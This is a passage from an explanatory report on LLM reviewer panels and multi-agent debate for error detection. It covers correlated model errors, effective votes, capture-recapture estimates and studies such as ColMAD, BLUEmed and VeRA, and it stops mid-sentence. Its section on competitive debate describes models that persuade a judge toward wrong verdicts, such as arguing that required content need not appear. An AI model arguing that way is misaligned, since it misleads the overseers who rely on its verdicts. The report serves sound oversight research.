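Liu and colleagues measured this with human reviewers. In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent some submissions to two committees that did not communicate, usually with three or four reviewers each. The public data covers 298 accepted papers and 2,319 reviews. After merging matching criticisms, the researchers found an average of 27 distinct issues per paper, 81% of which were raised by only one reviewer.

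So many single mentions, like the low overlap between the two committees, suggest that further reviewers would find still more issues. The researchers estimated the total with the Chao2 formula, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed:

S = S_obs + [(m − 1) / m] × f₁(f₁ − 1) / [2(f₂ + 1)]

Here S_obs is the number of issues observed, m is the number of reviewers, f₁ is the number of issues raised by exactly one reviewer, and f₂ is the number raised by exactly two. The estimate for a typical paper was about 90 issues, and one reviewer raised on average about 6% of the estimated total.

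That total includes mistaken criticisms. In the worked case, applying the formula to the real errors alone gives an estimate of about one unseen error, close to the true figure of 1.28. Applying it to the full list of issues gives about 24, because usually only one reviewer raises any given false alarm. A review system could use the formula to estimate how many errors it missed, but only after removing the false alarms.

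The researchers had Grok 4.5 check the criticisms against the text of 101 papers. The model could refute a criticism only by quoting at least eight consecutive words from the paper. It could uphold one only if the criticism said something was missing and a search under at least three terms did not find it. In a test with known answers, it gave the right verdict in 48 of 50 cases.

Among 5,527 criticisms that the paper itself could settle, the model upheld 34.1% and refuted 18.2%. The rest were partly right, unclear or impossible to settle from the text. Across all the criticisms checked, the model upheld and refuted criticisms at the same rates, to within 0.8 percentage points, whether or not the other committee had also raised them.

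In the worked case, each additional reviewer who raises an issue multiplies the odds that it is real by 13.5. The NeurIPS result suggests a factor close to 1, which would mean that mistaken criticisms are about as likely to be repeated by another reviewer as correct ones. For example, an unclear passage could mislead several readers in the same way. If LLM reviewers behave like this, discarding contested issues would lose real errors without improving precision.

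However, the comparison may hide a real benefit of agreement. The model checked the final published papers, not the versions the reviewers had read. Authors could have added a missing experiment or citation after the review, which would make a correct criticism look wrong. Of the refuted criticisms, 89.1% depended on something being missing. Authors may also have been more likely to fix a problem that both committees mentioned, so correct criticisms could have looked wrong more often when the committees agreed.

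The area chairs, who wrote the committees' decision notes, were more likely to include an issue if more reviewers raised it. Their notes included 5.7% of the issues that one reviewer raised, 27.1% of those that two raised and 56.5% of those that three or more raised. Whether the paper supported an issue made little difference. Among issues from a single reviewer, the chairs included about 5% of both those that the model upheld and those that it refuted.

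## When reviewers make the same mistakes

The calculations for the agreement threshold assumed that each reviewer decides independently whether to flag a statement. In practice, language models often make correlated errors, meaning they go wrong on the same statements more often than independent reviewers would. Two reviewers may therefore raise the same false alarm, which then becomes an agreed issue and skips the vote. All the reviewers may also overlook the same error, in which case it never reaches the debate.

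Reviewers can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so if many web pages give an outdated dosage for the trial drug, all three reviewers may object to the correct one. Models from one family also share design and training methods, and copies of a single model differ only in the random variation of their output. If the reviewers share a prompt that doesn't mention dates, they may all fail to check them. If they all rely on a trial report that contains a misprint, they may all object to a summary that gives the right figure. Some errors are also hard to notice, and even reviewers with nothing in common would tend to miss the same ones.

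### The worked case with a shared cause

The worked case had 20 real errors, 100 correct statements and three reviewers, each of whom flagged a real error with probability 0.6 and a correct statement with probability 0.1. Suppose that on half of the statements all three reviewers now make the same decision, with the same probabilities as before, and on the other half they still decide independently. Each reviewer alone still finds an average of 12 real errors and raises an average of 10 false alarms.

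All three reviewers flag 6 of the 10 real errors in the common half, and none flags the other 4. In the independent half, at least two reviewers flag 6.48 of the 10, bringing the total to 12.48 real errors flagged by agreement. All three reviewers also raise the same 5 false alarms in the common half, and the independent half adds 1.4 agreed false alarms.

| Reviewers who flag it | Real errors | Correct statements | Share of flags that are real | Same share with independent reviewers |
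|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 8.16 | 5.05 | 62% | 98% |
| Two | 4.32 | 1.35 | 76% | 76% |
| One | 2.88 | 12.15 | 19% | 19% |
| None | 4.64 | 81.45 | – | – |

When reviewers make the same mistakes, the precision of the agreed issues falls from 82% to 66%, while recall falls only from 65% to 62%. The number of errors that all three reviewers miss rises from 1.28 to 4.64. Even if debate resolved every contested issue correctly, recall would reach only 77% and precision 71%, compared with 94% and 87% for independent reviewers.

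Issues that all three reviewers raise are less reliable here than issues that exactly two raise. This is partly an artefact of the model, in which reviewers can split two to one only when they decide independently. But it shows why a procedure shouldn't treat unanimity as proof of an error.

### How often models fail together

Multiple-choice tests make shared mistakes easy to measure, because two models that both get a question wrong can still choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42.3% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 12.7% and 33.3% of the time.

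More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers design wrong options to be tempting, and even dissimilar models can pick the same one.

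Shared mistakes can limit the accuracy of a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions to answer from memory. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

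Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors, but the models also differed greatly in ability. Their average accuracy was about 75%, so the vote did much better than a typical model. It lost to the best one partly because it gave every model equal weight. The 98.4% figure is also inflated, because with four options and 15 models, some right answers will be lucky guesses.

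Agreement among copies of one model can be even more misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 participants in a university course, who drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers were the same in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. In an exploratory comparison with three Claude models, GPT and Claude also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance for two of the three model sizes. Agreement was still a weak positive sign of correctness for every model and test, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match.

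### How many votes a panel is worth

A single number can summarise how much correlation weakens a panel. If each of n votes has variance σ², and every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For independent votes, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. The correlated panel therefore gives as precise an average as a smaller number of independent votes, known as the effective number of votes:

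n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the worked case with a shared cause, any two reviewers have a correlation of 0.5 on both real errors and correct statements. The three reviewers therefore count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent votes. Adding reviewers helps less and less, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two votes at this correlation.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking a claim against a source. The correct answer was whichever most of 100 human annotators chose. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent votes.

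All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent models of the same accuracy. Accuracy was still higher on unanimous items (90.9%) than on the rest (63.1%). But the majority vote was 72.0% accurate overall, barely above the best single model's 71.8%, and it was less accurate than the best model on two other sets of items.

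Some items were hard for everyone, but that doesn't seem to be the main cause of the shared mistakes. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and estimated that it explained 7% to 34% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent models, depending on the dataset and method. Changing how the votes were counted, by weighting the models by accuracy or estimating each model's error rates from the pattern of votes, closed at most 11% of the gap.

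*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on a different task, choosing the better of two responses to a prompt. The table shows the results for 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
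| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Because they come from different companies, a review panel of all three would look varied, but it would be worth less than one and a half votes by this measure.

However, the effective number of votes measures how much the votes overlap, not how accurate they are. The three leading models had about half as many effective votes as the five small ones, but were right far more often. A panel's average correlation can also hide a group of reviewers that fail together. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that judges with a shared bias were wrong more often. The measured correlation of a ten-judge panel then fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and its effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0,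 although its majority decisions became less reliable. Anyone choosing a panel should therefore look at accuracy and at which reviewers fail together, as well as the average correlation.

### Errors that no reviewer flags

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how often a panel of models unanimously accepts a false claim. Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) judged short claims from memory, including 300 with an altered number and 300 with an altered name. The main analysis kept only the false claims that GPT-4o recognised as false, to exclude those that were too obscure. The panel unanimously accepted 15.9% of the remaining claims with a wrong number, about three times the rate expected if the models' errors were independent. For wrong names, the rate was only 3.1%, but that was 18 times the expected rate.

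Zhou and Lin also tested a policy similar to debating only contested issues. It consulted a trusted reference when the three models disagreed, and otherwise accepted their verdict. It accepted 20.1% of all the claims with a wrong number, because the models had accepted those claims unanimously and so they were never checked. When the policy instead checked every claim that a majority had accepted, it accepted no claims with a wrong number.

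Larger models didn't remove the risk. On 190 false scientific claims, the small panel unanimously accepted 10 from memory, while a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21.

When the small models had a trusted reference for each claim, they no longer unanimously accepted any false claims in either the main test or the test with scientific claims. SummQ gives its reviewers the source document, so they should be less prone to this problem than models that judge from memory. But the references in the main test were short and directly contradicted the altered claims, whereas a reviewer of a long document has to find the relevant passage first. In the test with scientific claims, where the references included full abstracts, the models' errors were still somewhat correlated.

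The reviewers' lists can provide a rough estimate of how many errors they all missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an 1896 estimate of the number of fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark. Suppose reviewer 1 finds n₁ real errors, reviewer 2 finds n₂, and m errors appear on both lists. Reviewer 2 has then found a share m/n₁ of reviewer 1's errors. If the two are independent, reviewer 2 should have found about the same share of all N errors, which gives

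N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

In the original worked case, two reviewers find 12 errors each and have 7.2 in common, so the estimate is 144 / 7.2 = 20, which is correct. With the shared cause, they have 9.6 in common and the estimate drops to 144 / 9.6 = 15. Together they have found 14.4 errors, so by the formula fewer than one is left, when the true number is 5.6.

Song's comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 shows the same bias with real models. The formula gives an estimate of 102 planted errors when applied to their two lists, but there were actually 150. The estimate implies that the two models missed about 17 errors, when they missed 65.

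The estimate is therefore better read as a minimum when reviewers tend to find the same errors. As with the Chao2 formula, someone has to remove the false alarms first. The method also needs more reviewers than most panels have. For inspections of software documents, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies capture-recapture to AI-assisted work and treats different AI tools as independently developed versions, but the evidence on correlated errors makes this assumption doubtful.

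A more direct check is to have a person compare a random sample of unflagged statements with the source. This takes time, but it doesn't depend on the reviewers being independent. Omissions would need a separate check because they leave no statement to sample.

### Choosing reviewers that fail differently

Using different models reduces shared mistakes, most of all when they replace several copies of one model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 when one model answered repeatedly, 0.52 for different models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. At these correlations, a panel of three has 1.27, 1.47 and 1.55 effective votes, respectively. On two difficult tests where the leading models were equally strong, using different models barely improved accuracy.

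Other results also suggest that choosing models from different developers does little to prevent shared mistakes. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all between families. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93. This fits SummQ's results, in which mixed panels scored about the same as copies of one strong model.

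Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation much more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best models alone did better still. On a second set of 300 pairs, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for those three. A weak reviewer is useful only if it finds errors that the strong ones miss without adding too many false alarms. In the benchmark of planted errors in scientific papers, the two small review models found almost nothing.

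It may be better to choose models by how differently they behave than by who made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts by compressing the answers together, since shared patterns make the combined file smaller. Pairs of models whose answers shared fewer patterns also shared fewer errors on ten unrelated tests, although the association was modest (a rank correlation of −0.216 after accounting for ability and similarity of meaning). For a review panel, it would be simpler to run candidate reviewers on texts with known errors and choose a combination that misses few of the same errors.

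Changing the wording of the prompt does little by itself to stop models from making the same mistakes. When Kohli reworded the question or reversed the order of the possible answers, the nine models were still worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.94. But these prompts all asked the same question, so the results don't show what happens when one reviewer looks for wrong numbers and another looks for omissions.

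Giving reviewers different evidence can change what they notice, as trusted references did for Zhou and Lin's panel. But references can also lead reviewers to miss the same errors. In a test with self-contradictory claims, a majority of the three models wrongly accepted about 1% of the claims when working from memory and 14% when given a reference. The models may have focused on comparing each claim with the reference and checked less carefully whether the claim made sense. A panel could therefore include one reviewer that reads the text without the reference and looks only for internal contradictions.

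Giving one model several specialised roles doesn't make its errors independent. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two roles quote evidence about a claim. An auditor judges what each quotation shows without knowing how the role that quoted it interpreted it, and a program derives the verdict. In an early test with one model in every role, the system reached a verdict on 50 claims and was wrong on 22. The same model working as a single judge was also wrong on all 22.

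The main experiment used 300 claims, and the system abstained on almost half of them. When it did decide, it was right 77% to 81% of the time, whichever models filled the roles. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single judge's. Every role read the same prepared evidence and answered much the same question, which may explain this result.

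*Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) reports much lower correlations, between 0.05 and 0.25, for CodeX-Verify, a system of four agents that check code for correctness, security, performance and style. Four reviewers with an average correlation of 0.15 would be worth about 2.8 independent votes. However, the agents are rule-based programs, not language models, and three of them rarely flag anything. On 29 test programs, the correctness agent alone caught 79% of the bugs, the security agent caught 4%, and the other two caught none. All four together caught 75%.

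Rajan found that average accuracy rose from 32.8% with one agent to 72.4% with four. But the correctness agent is one of the four single agents and is in half of the pairs, three quarters of the groups of three, and the full system, so much of the rise may come from including it more often. The full system also flagged half of the correct programs in a larger set of 99. CodeX-Verify is therefore weak evidence for specialised LLM reviewers, since a low correlation between reviewers is of little use if most of them find almost nothing.

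A human reader may differ from the models more than the models differ from one another. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine attempts, by people and by models, to select the relevant records for a research review. Of the 316 records that proved relevant, seven were selected in only one attempt, always by a human, and six of those seven came from one reviewer working alone. The study could not count relevant records missed in all the original attempts, because nobody checked the relevance of records that none of them had selected.

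## How reviewers debate a contested issue

In a panel of three, a contested issue usually needs only one more vote, because the reviewer who raised it tends to keep supporting it. The other two may have overlooked the issue rather than rejected it, so they may be considering it for the first time during the debate.

A reviewer asked about a contested issue may recognize an error it missed at first. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) observe in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* that models told a summary is unfaithful to its source can find correct arguments they would otherwise have missed. But a model told that something is wrong may also agree without checking, or construct a plausible argument for a false alarm. The vote is the same in each case, so debate is useful only if it leads reviewers to endorse real errors much more often than false alarms.

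### A debate about the missing caveat

In the drug trial example, only Reviewer 3 reported the missing caveat about patients under 65. A full debate about it could go as follows:

1. The system shows all three reviewers the summary, the trial report and the issue, along with the sentence that Reviewer 3 quoted from the report.
2. Each reviewer looks for the caveat in both texts and gives a verdict, a reason and a quotation.
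3. The reviewers read one another's answers and respond. If Reviewer 1 quotes a line of the summary that mentions the age limit, Reviewer 3 must withdraw the issue or explain why that line is not enough.
4. The debate stops when the reviewers agree or reach the limit on rounds.
5. A vote or a separate judge decides whether to accept the issue.

In SummQ, every reviewer argues for whichever side it prefers. If Reviewers 1 and 2 both accept an issue at once, neither argues against it. Koupaee and colleagues prevent this in MADISSE, their system for judging whether summaries are faithful. It tells half of the models to start from the belief that the summary is faithful and the other half from the opposite belief, whatever they would have concluded themselves. The models can change their positions in later rounds. The system also shuffles the arguments before each round so that their order doesn't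 favour one side.

The rule for stopping also matters. In Wang and colleagues' SummQ, reviewers complete a fixed number of rounds even if they all agree after the first, whereas MADISSE stops as soon as its models agree. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), 24.3% of debates ended after one round and 36.7% ran for five or more. A consensus after one round was right about 82% of the time, while longer debates were much less reliable. A long debate is therefore a useful warning sign, and a system could send such issues to a person. The extra rounds don't necessarily cause the mistakes, since harder questions probably take longer to settle.

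If MADISSE's models still disagree after the last round, several adjudicators read the final arguments, each in a different random order, and take a majority vote. Koupaee and colleagues note that the adjudicators may choose the wrong side, or a model's argument may lead others to abandon a correct verdict. MADISSE can therefore run several separate debates and combine their results, so that a bad argument in one debate can't influence the others.

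Some issues have no correct yes-or-no answer. One summary in their paper describes Angela Merkel speaking "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is unfaithful to the article if this means that Trump commented on both subjects, but faithful if it means that Merkel spoke after his comments on climate change and after Brexit itself. Both readings are grammatical, so reviewers can't determine which is right by debating further. The best response is to reword the sentence, but reviewers can recommend this only if "ambiguous" is one of the verdicts available to them.

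### What debate adds to the worked case

In the worked case with independent reviewers, the agreed issues contain 12.96 real errors and 2.8 false alarms, and the contested issues contain 5.76 real errors and 24.3 false alarms. If debate upholds 70% of the real contested issues and 20% of the false ones, it adds about 4.0 real errors and 4.9 false alarms to the accepted issues. Recall then rises from 65% to 85%, but precision falls from 82% to 69%.

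Precision falls even though the debate is much better than chance, because there are so many false alarms to begin with. Let R_A and F_A be the numbers of real errors and false alarms among the agreed issues, and R_C and F_C the corresponding numbers among the contested issues. If debate upholds a real contested issue with probability u and a false one with probability v, then

precision = (R_A + uR_C) / (R_A + uR_C + F_A + vF_C)

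Precision stays the same only if the upheld issues contain real errors and false alarms in the same ratio as the agreed issues:

uR_C / (vF_C) = R_A / F_A

Solving for u/v gives

u/v = (R_A / F_A) × (F_C / R_C) = (12.96 / 2.8) × (24.3 / 5.76) ≈ 19.5

To avoid lowering precision, debate must therefore be about 19.5 times as likely to uphold a real contested issue as a false one. In the example it is only 3.5 times as likely. If it still upheld 70% of the real issues, it could uphold no more than 3.6% of the false ones.

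Lower precision may still be acceptable if it means missing fewer errors. If a missed error is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm, accepting the issues that debate upholds is better than rejecting all contested issues. Accepting every contested issue is best only if a missed error is more than about 11 times as bad. These ratios don't account for the resources the debate uses.

The required ratio is lower when agreement is less reliable, because the agreed issues already contain more false alarms, not because the debate is any better. In the version of the worked case where reviewers often make the same mistakes, debate would have to be only about 8.2 times as likely to uphold a real contested issue as a false one.

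The voting rule also makes a big difference. Suppose Reviewer 3 always supports its own issue, so the issue needs a vote from only one of the other two reviewers. If Reviewers 1 and 2 each independently endorse 45% of real contested issues and 11% of false ones, at least one of them endorses about 70% of the real issues and 20% of the false ones, as in the example.

Requiring both of them to endorse the issue gives a very different result:

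| Contested issues accepted | Real errors accepted in total | False alarms accepted in total | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 2.8 | 82% | 65% |
| Those with at least one endorsement | 17.0 | 7.7 | 69% | 85% |
| Those with two endorsements | 14.1 | 3.1 | 82% | 71% |

A unanimous vote keeps precision almost unchanged but catches far fewer errors. Its advantage would shrink if the two reviewers tended to accept the same false alarms.

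### Competitive and collaborative debate

Assigning reviewers opposing sides ensures that someone challenges the issue, but it can reward a reviewer for defending a wrong answer well. *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares competitive debate with a collaborative version called ColMAD.

In ColMAD, two models first decide separately whether a response contains an error. If they agree, that is the verdict. If they disagree, each defends its answer for two rounds, but its instructions are to help find the truth, point out what the other has missed and adopt any valid points. Each debater must:

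- propose two to four checks that could settle the question, and apply them to both sides;
- quote the task's requirements;
- address the other side's strongest correct point;
- name one way its own argument could be wrong, and state its confidence.

A program marks which quotations match the text exactly. The judge, which is the same model as the first debater, sees these marks and gives the verdict.

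Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for collaboration. For a message m, let

l(m) = log [P(m | error) / P(m | no error)]

where both probabilities also depend on the debaters' original answers. An ideal judge adds l(m) to the evidence it already has. If a debater can argue equally well for an error whether or not one exists, the two probabilities are equal and l(m) is zero. The judge should then ignore the argument. In the paper's model of two dishonest competitors, the debate therefore can't improve on their original answers. Collaborating debaters can improve on them if their messages contain new information, but the proof doesn't show that real models will provide any.

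By the same reasoning, a successful vote in the worked case multiplies the odds that a contested issue is real by 3.5.

The experiment used 420 GPT-4 responses to three tasks: writing maths problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether questions were answerable. The table shows the average F1 score across the tasks for some of the pairs tested. For random choice, the researchers kept the verdict when the two models agreed and picked one of their verdicts at random when they didn't.

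| First debater and judge | Second debater | Better model alone | Random choice | Competitive debate | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.9 | 74.3 | 61.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini | 74.9 | 74.3 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 32.3 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 | 78.0 |
| QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 51.8 | 80.0 |

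Competitive debate did worse than choosing at random between the two models' answers. In the researchers' first comparison, between GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, debate usually raised precision but severely reduced recall. Debaters misread the task's requirements, made overconfident claims or shifted attention to side issues. One debater argued that a maths problem didn't need to include a cost that the instructions had asked for. If reviewers of a summary argued this way, they could persuade the panel to reject real errors that only one reviewer had found.

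ColMAD avoided that loss, but its gains over single models are less impressive than they look. About 62% of the responses contained errors, so a detector that flagged every response would have an average F1 of 76.8. Only two of the eight debater pairs beat that score with ColMAD. Chen and colleagues also report F2, which gives recall more weight, and by that measure no pair did as well as flagging everything. The F1 and F2 scores therefore don't show whether collaboration made the judge better at telling wrong responses from correct ones or just led it to flag more responses.

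The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of collaboration, because ColMAD adds other requirements, such as self-criticism and confidence estimates. But it is good evidence against telling reviewers to win the debate.

### Separate sources and a judge

Debaters who read the same evidence may misunderstand it in the same way. *BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives one debater passages from the Mayo Clinic and the other passages from WebMD. The system looks for plausible but wrong medical terms that have replaced the correct ones, such as "atrial flutter" instead of "atrial fibrillation".

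Each debater writes an argument of up to 300 words that gives the wrong term, the correct term and the supporting evidence. Each debater must presume that the note is correct unless it finds an obvious and clinically significant error. In a second round, each reads and answers the other's argument, unless they already agree on the verdict and, if they find an error, on both the wrong term and the correct one.

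A judge then reads the arguments and further passages from both sources, but not the note itself. This is meant to stop the judge from forming its own opinion of the note, but it also means the judge can't check directly whether a debater has described the note correctly. Finally, a set of rules can overturn a finding of an error, for example if neither debater has named both a wrong term and its replacement. If both debaters independently find an error and supply valid terms, their agreement overrides the judge and the other rules.

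You and colleagues tested BLUEmed on 597 clinical notes, 311 of which contained an error planted by medical experts. The table gives results for GPT-4o without and then with worked examples in the prompt.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with Mayo Clinic passages | 60.7% / 73.7% | 58.2% / 28.0% | 58.6% / 57.3% |
| One model with WebMD passages | 59.0% / 77.5% | 62.1% / 29.9% | 57.8% / 59.0% |
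| Debate without retrieved passages | 54.4% / 55.4% | 86.8% / 80.2% | 55.3% / 55.9% |
| BLUEmed | 72.0% / 73.3% | 62.1% / 63.9% | 67.7% / 69.1% |

Debate without retrieved passages did little to separate correct notes from incorrect ones. Its precision was only two to three points higher than the 52.1% that flagging every note would give. The debaters found most of the errors, but they also objected to most of the correct notes.

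BLUEmed was more accurate than any of the alternatives, but the experiment doesn't show how much of this came from debate. Without worked examples, it had about the same recall as a single model with retrieved passages, and the improvement was almost entirely in precision. The final rules are meant to remove false alarms, so they could account for much of that improvement. A fairer baseline would give one model both sources and the same rules. BLUEmed also makes four to six model calls per note, which cost about $0.04.

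The debate's results depended heavily on the model and the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 69.2% accuracy without examples but only 53.9% with them, when it flagged most notes. Llama 3.2 3B found only 7.4% of the errors without examples. The newer GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-4o in both conditions.

When a summary has only one source document, reviewers can't use separate sources in this way, but they could still search the document independently and quote different passages.

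### An advocate for the text

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that includes a defender for the text under review. The system looks for limitations left out of a research paper, so its task is closer to finding omissions than false statements. Five "skeptics" each look for one kind of problem: overly broad claims, weak methods, theoretical gaps, missing details needed to reproduce the work, and unfairness.

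Each concern goes through four steps:

1. A skeptic states the concern and quotes evidence from the paper.
2. An advocate answers on behalf of the authors. It must use the paper's actual content and admit when the paper doesn't address the concern.
3. The skeptic revises the concern or withdraws it.
4. A moderator rules the concern valid, deflected or unclear. It can also open up to two more specific concerns, which go through the same steps.

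In one debate, a skeptic objected that an audio paper claimed "broad applicability" but tested only single-note instruments and singing. The advocate replied that the paper presented wider use as a future direction. The skeptic then narrowed its criticism to the claim of "high-fidelity generation", which was still too broad for the sounds tested. The reviewers couldn't have made that correction by only voting to keep or discard the original comment. If reviewers can revise an issue, they should vote on the revised version.

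On 100 papers, the system had 40.3% precision, compared with 22.5% for a single skeptic that reasoned step by step. Its ten highest-ranked concerns covered 36.1% of the known limitations, compared with 32.6% for the single skeptic. Both used Claude Opus 4.6. The full system made about 45 calls per paper and cost $2.40, while the single skeptic made one call and cost $0.08.

Specialisation seems to account for more of the gain than debate does. When one general skeptic went through the same four steps, precision was only 24.0%. The skeptic covered 7.6% of the limitations, partly because it raised few concerns. The experiment didn't test the five specialists without an advocate, so it can't show what debate added to their work.

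The debate also removed relatively few concerns, as only 13.6% ended with a ruling that the skeptic's point didn't hold. A final panel rejected only two of the 908 surviving concerns, but it also merged overlapping ones and corrected their categories and severity. The panel raised precision from 34.6% to 40.3%. Adding another level of more specific concerns reduced precision to 22.1% and raised coverage by only 1.3 points, because the skeptics divided concerns that were already narrow.

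Measured precision understates how many concerns were reasonable. The researchers examined 100 concerns that matched no known limitation and considered 67 of them valid or plausible. Another 20 repeated limitations that the authors had already acknowledged, and 13 were wrong. An advocate should have caught many of these last 33, but the models received only 12,000 characters of each paper, so an advocate couldn't cite answers in the text that the system had cut off.

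The system's quotations were also unreliable. Only 61.6% appeared word for word in the reviewed papers, compared with 78.2% for the single skeptic. The paper attributes this to models combining evidence from several sections. Combining evidence may help an explanation, but a paraphrase presented as a quotation is harder to check.

### Five ways of checking an answer

The largest gain comes from a side study in *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about generating new mathematics problems. The study used 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems; 58 of the answers were correct and 137 were wrong.

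Five copies of GPT-5.2 checked each answer in different ways. They examined the algebra, checked whether the theorems applied, solved the problem independently, tested boundary cases, and verified the numbers. In every round, each copy had to respond to an opposing claim and run a new check. These requirements make it harder for a model to simply agree.

The models could judge an answer supported, refuted or insufficiently justified, so they didn't have to call an answer wrong merely because they were unsure. The debate lasted at most five rounds, and a unanimous vote could end it after two full rounds. The system accepted an answer only if at least three of the five models explicitly supported it.

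The table compares this debate with a single GPT-5.2 judge, averaged over three runs:

| | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that were correct | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted, per run | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers rejected, per run | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Problems with every proposed answer judged correctly | 19.3 of 58 | 34.7 of 58 |

The first row is the precision that Cheng and colleagues report, which measures how well the system accepts correct answers. For error detection, accepting a wrong answer is a missed error and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm. By these definitions, debate raised recall from 82% to 98% and precision from 80% to 86%, so it mainly helped the system miss fewer errors.

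Even after debate, the reviewers rejected more than a third of the correct answers. Some solutions were hard to verify, some models raised mistaken objections, and some evidence was too mixed for an answer to get three votes.

The comparison is also uneven, because the debate used up to 25 calls per answer and the judge used one. Voting alone could explain much of the improvement. If five independent judges were each as accurate as the single judge, and an answer needed three votes, about 84% of the accepted answers would be correct. Five copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, so a real vote would probably be less accurate. To measure what the discussion added, the study would have needed to test five models that had the same roles but voted without seeing one another's arguments, and a single judge with a comparable amount of computation.

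## Whether debate leads reviewers to the right verdict

A debate that ends in a vote combines several reviewers' verdicts with a discussion among them. Most of the favourable results, including VeRA's, don't separate the effects of the two, so the discussion may not have helped.

### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. In its model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. It then reads what everyone answered, including itself, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer.

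Suppose three reviewers judge an issue that is real, and each starts with three balls for "real" and two for "false". Each has a 60% chance of giving the right verdict. Once they have read all three verdicts and added three balls, each urn holds eight:

| Right verdicts among the three | Chance of this happening | Each reviewer's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
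| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |

Weighted by how likely each row is, the last column averages 60%, the same as before. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. If pₜ is an agent's chance of being right in round t, then

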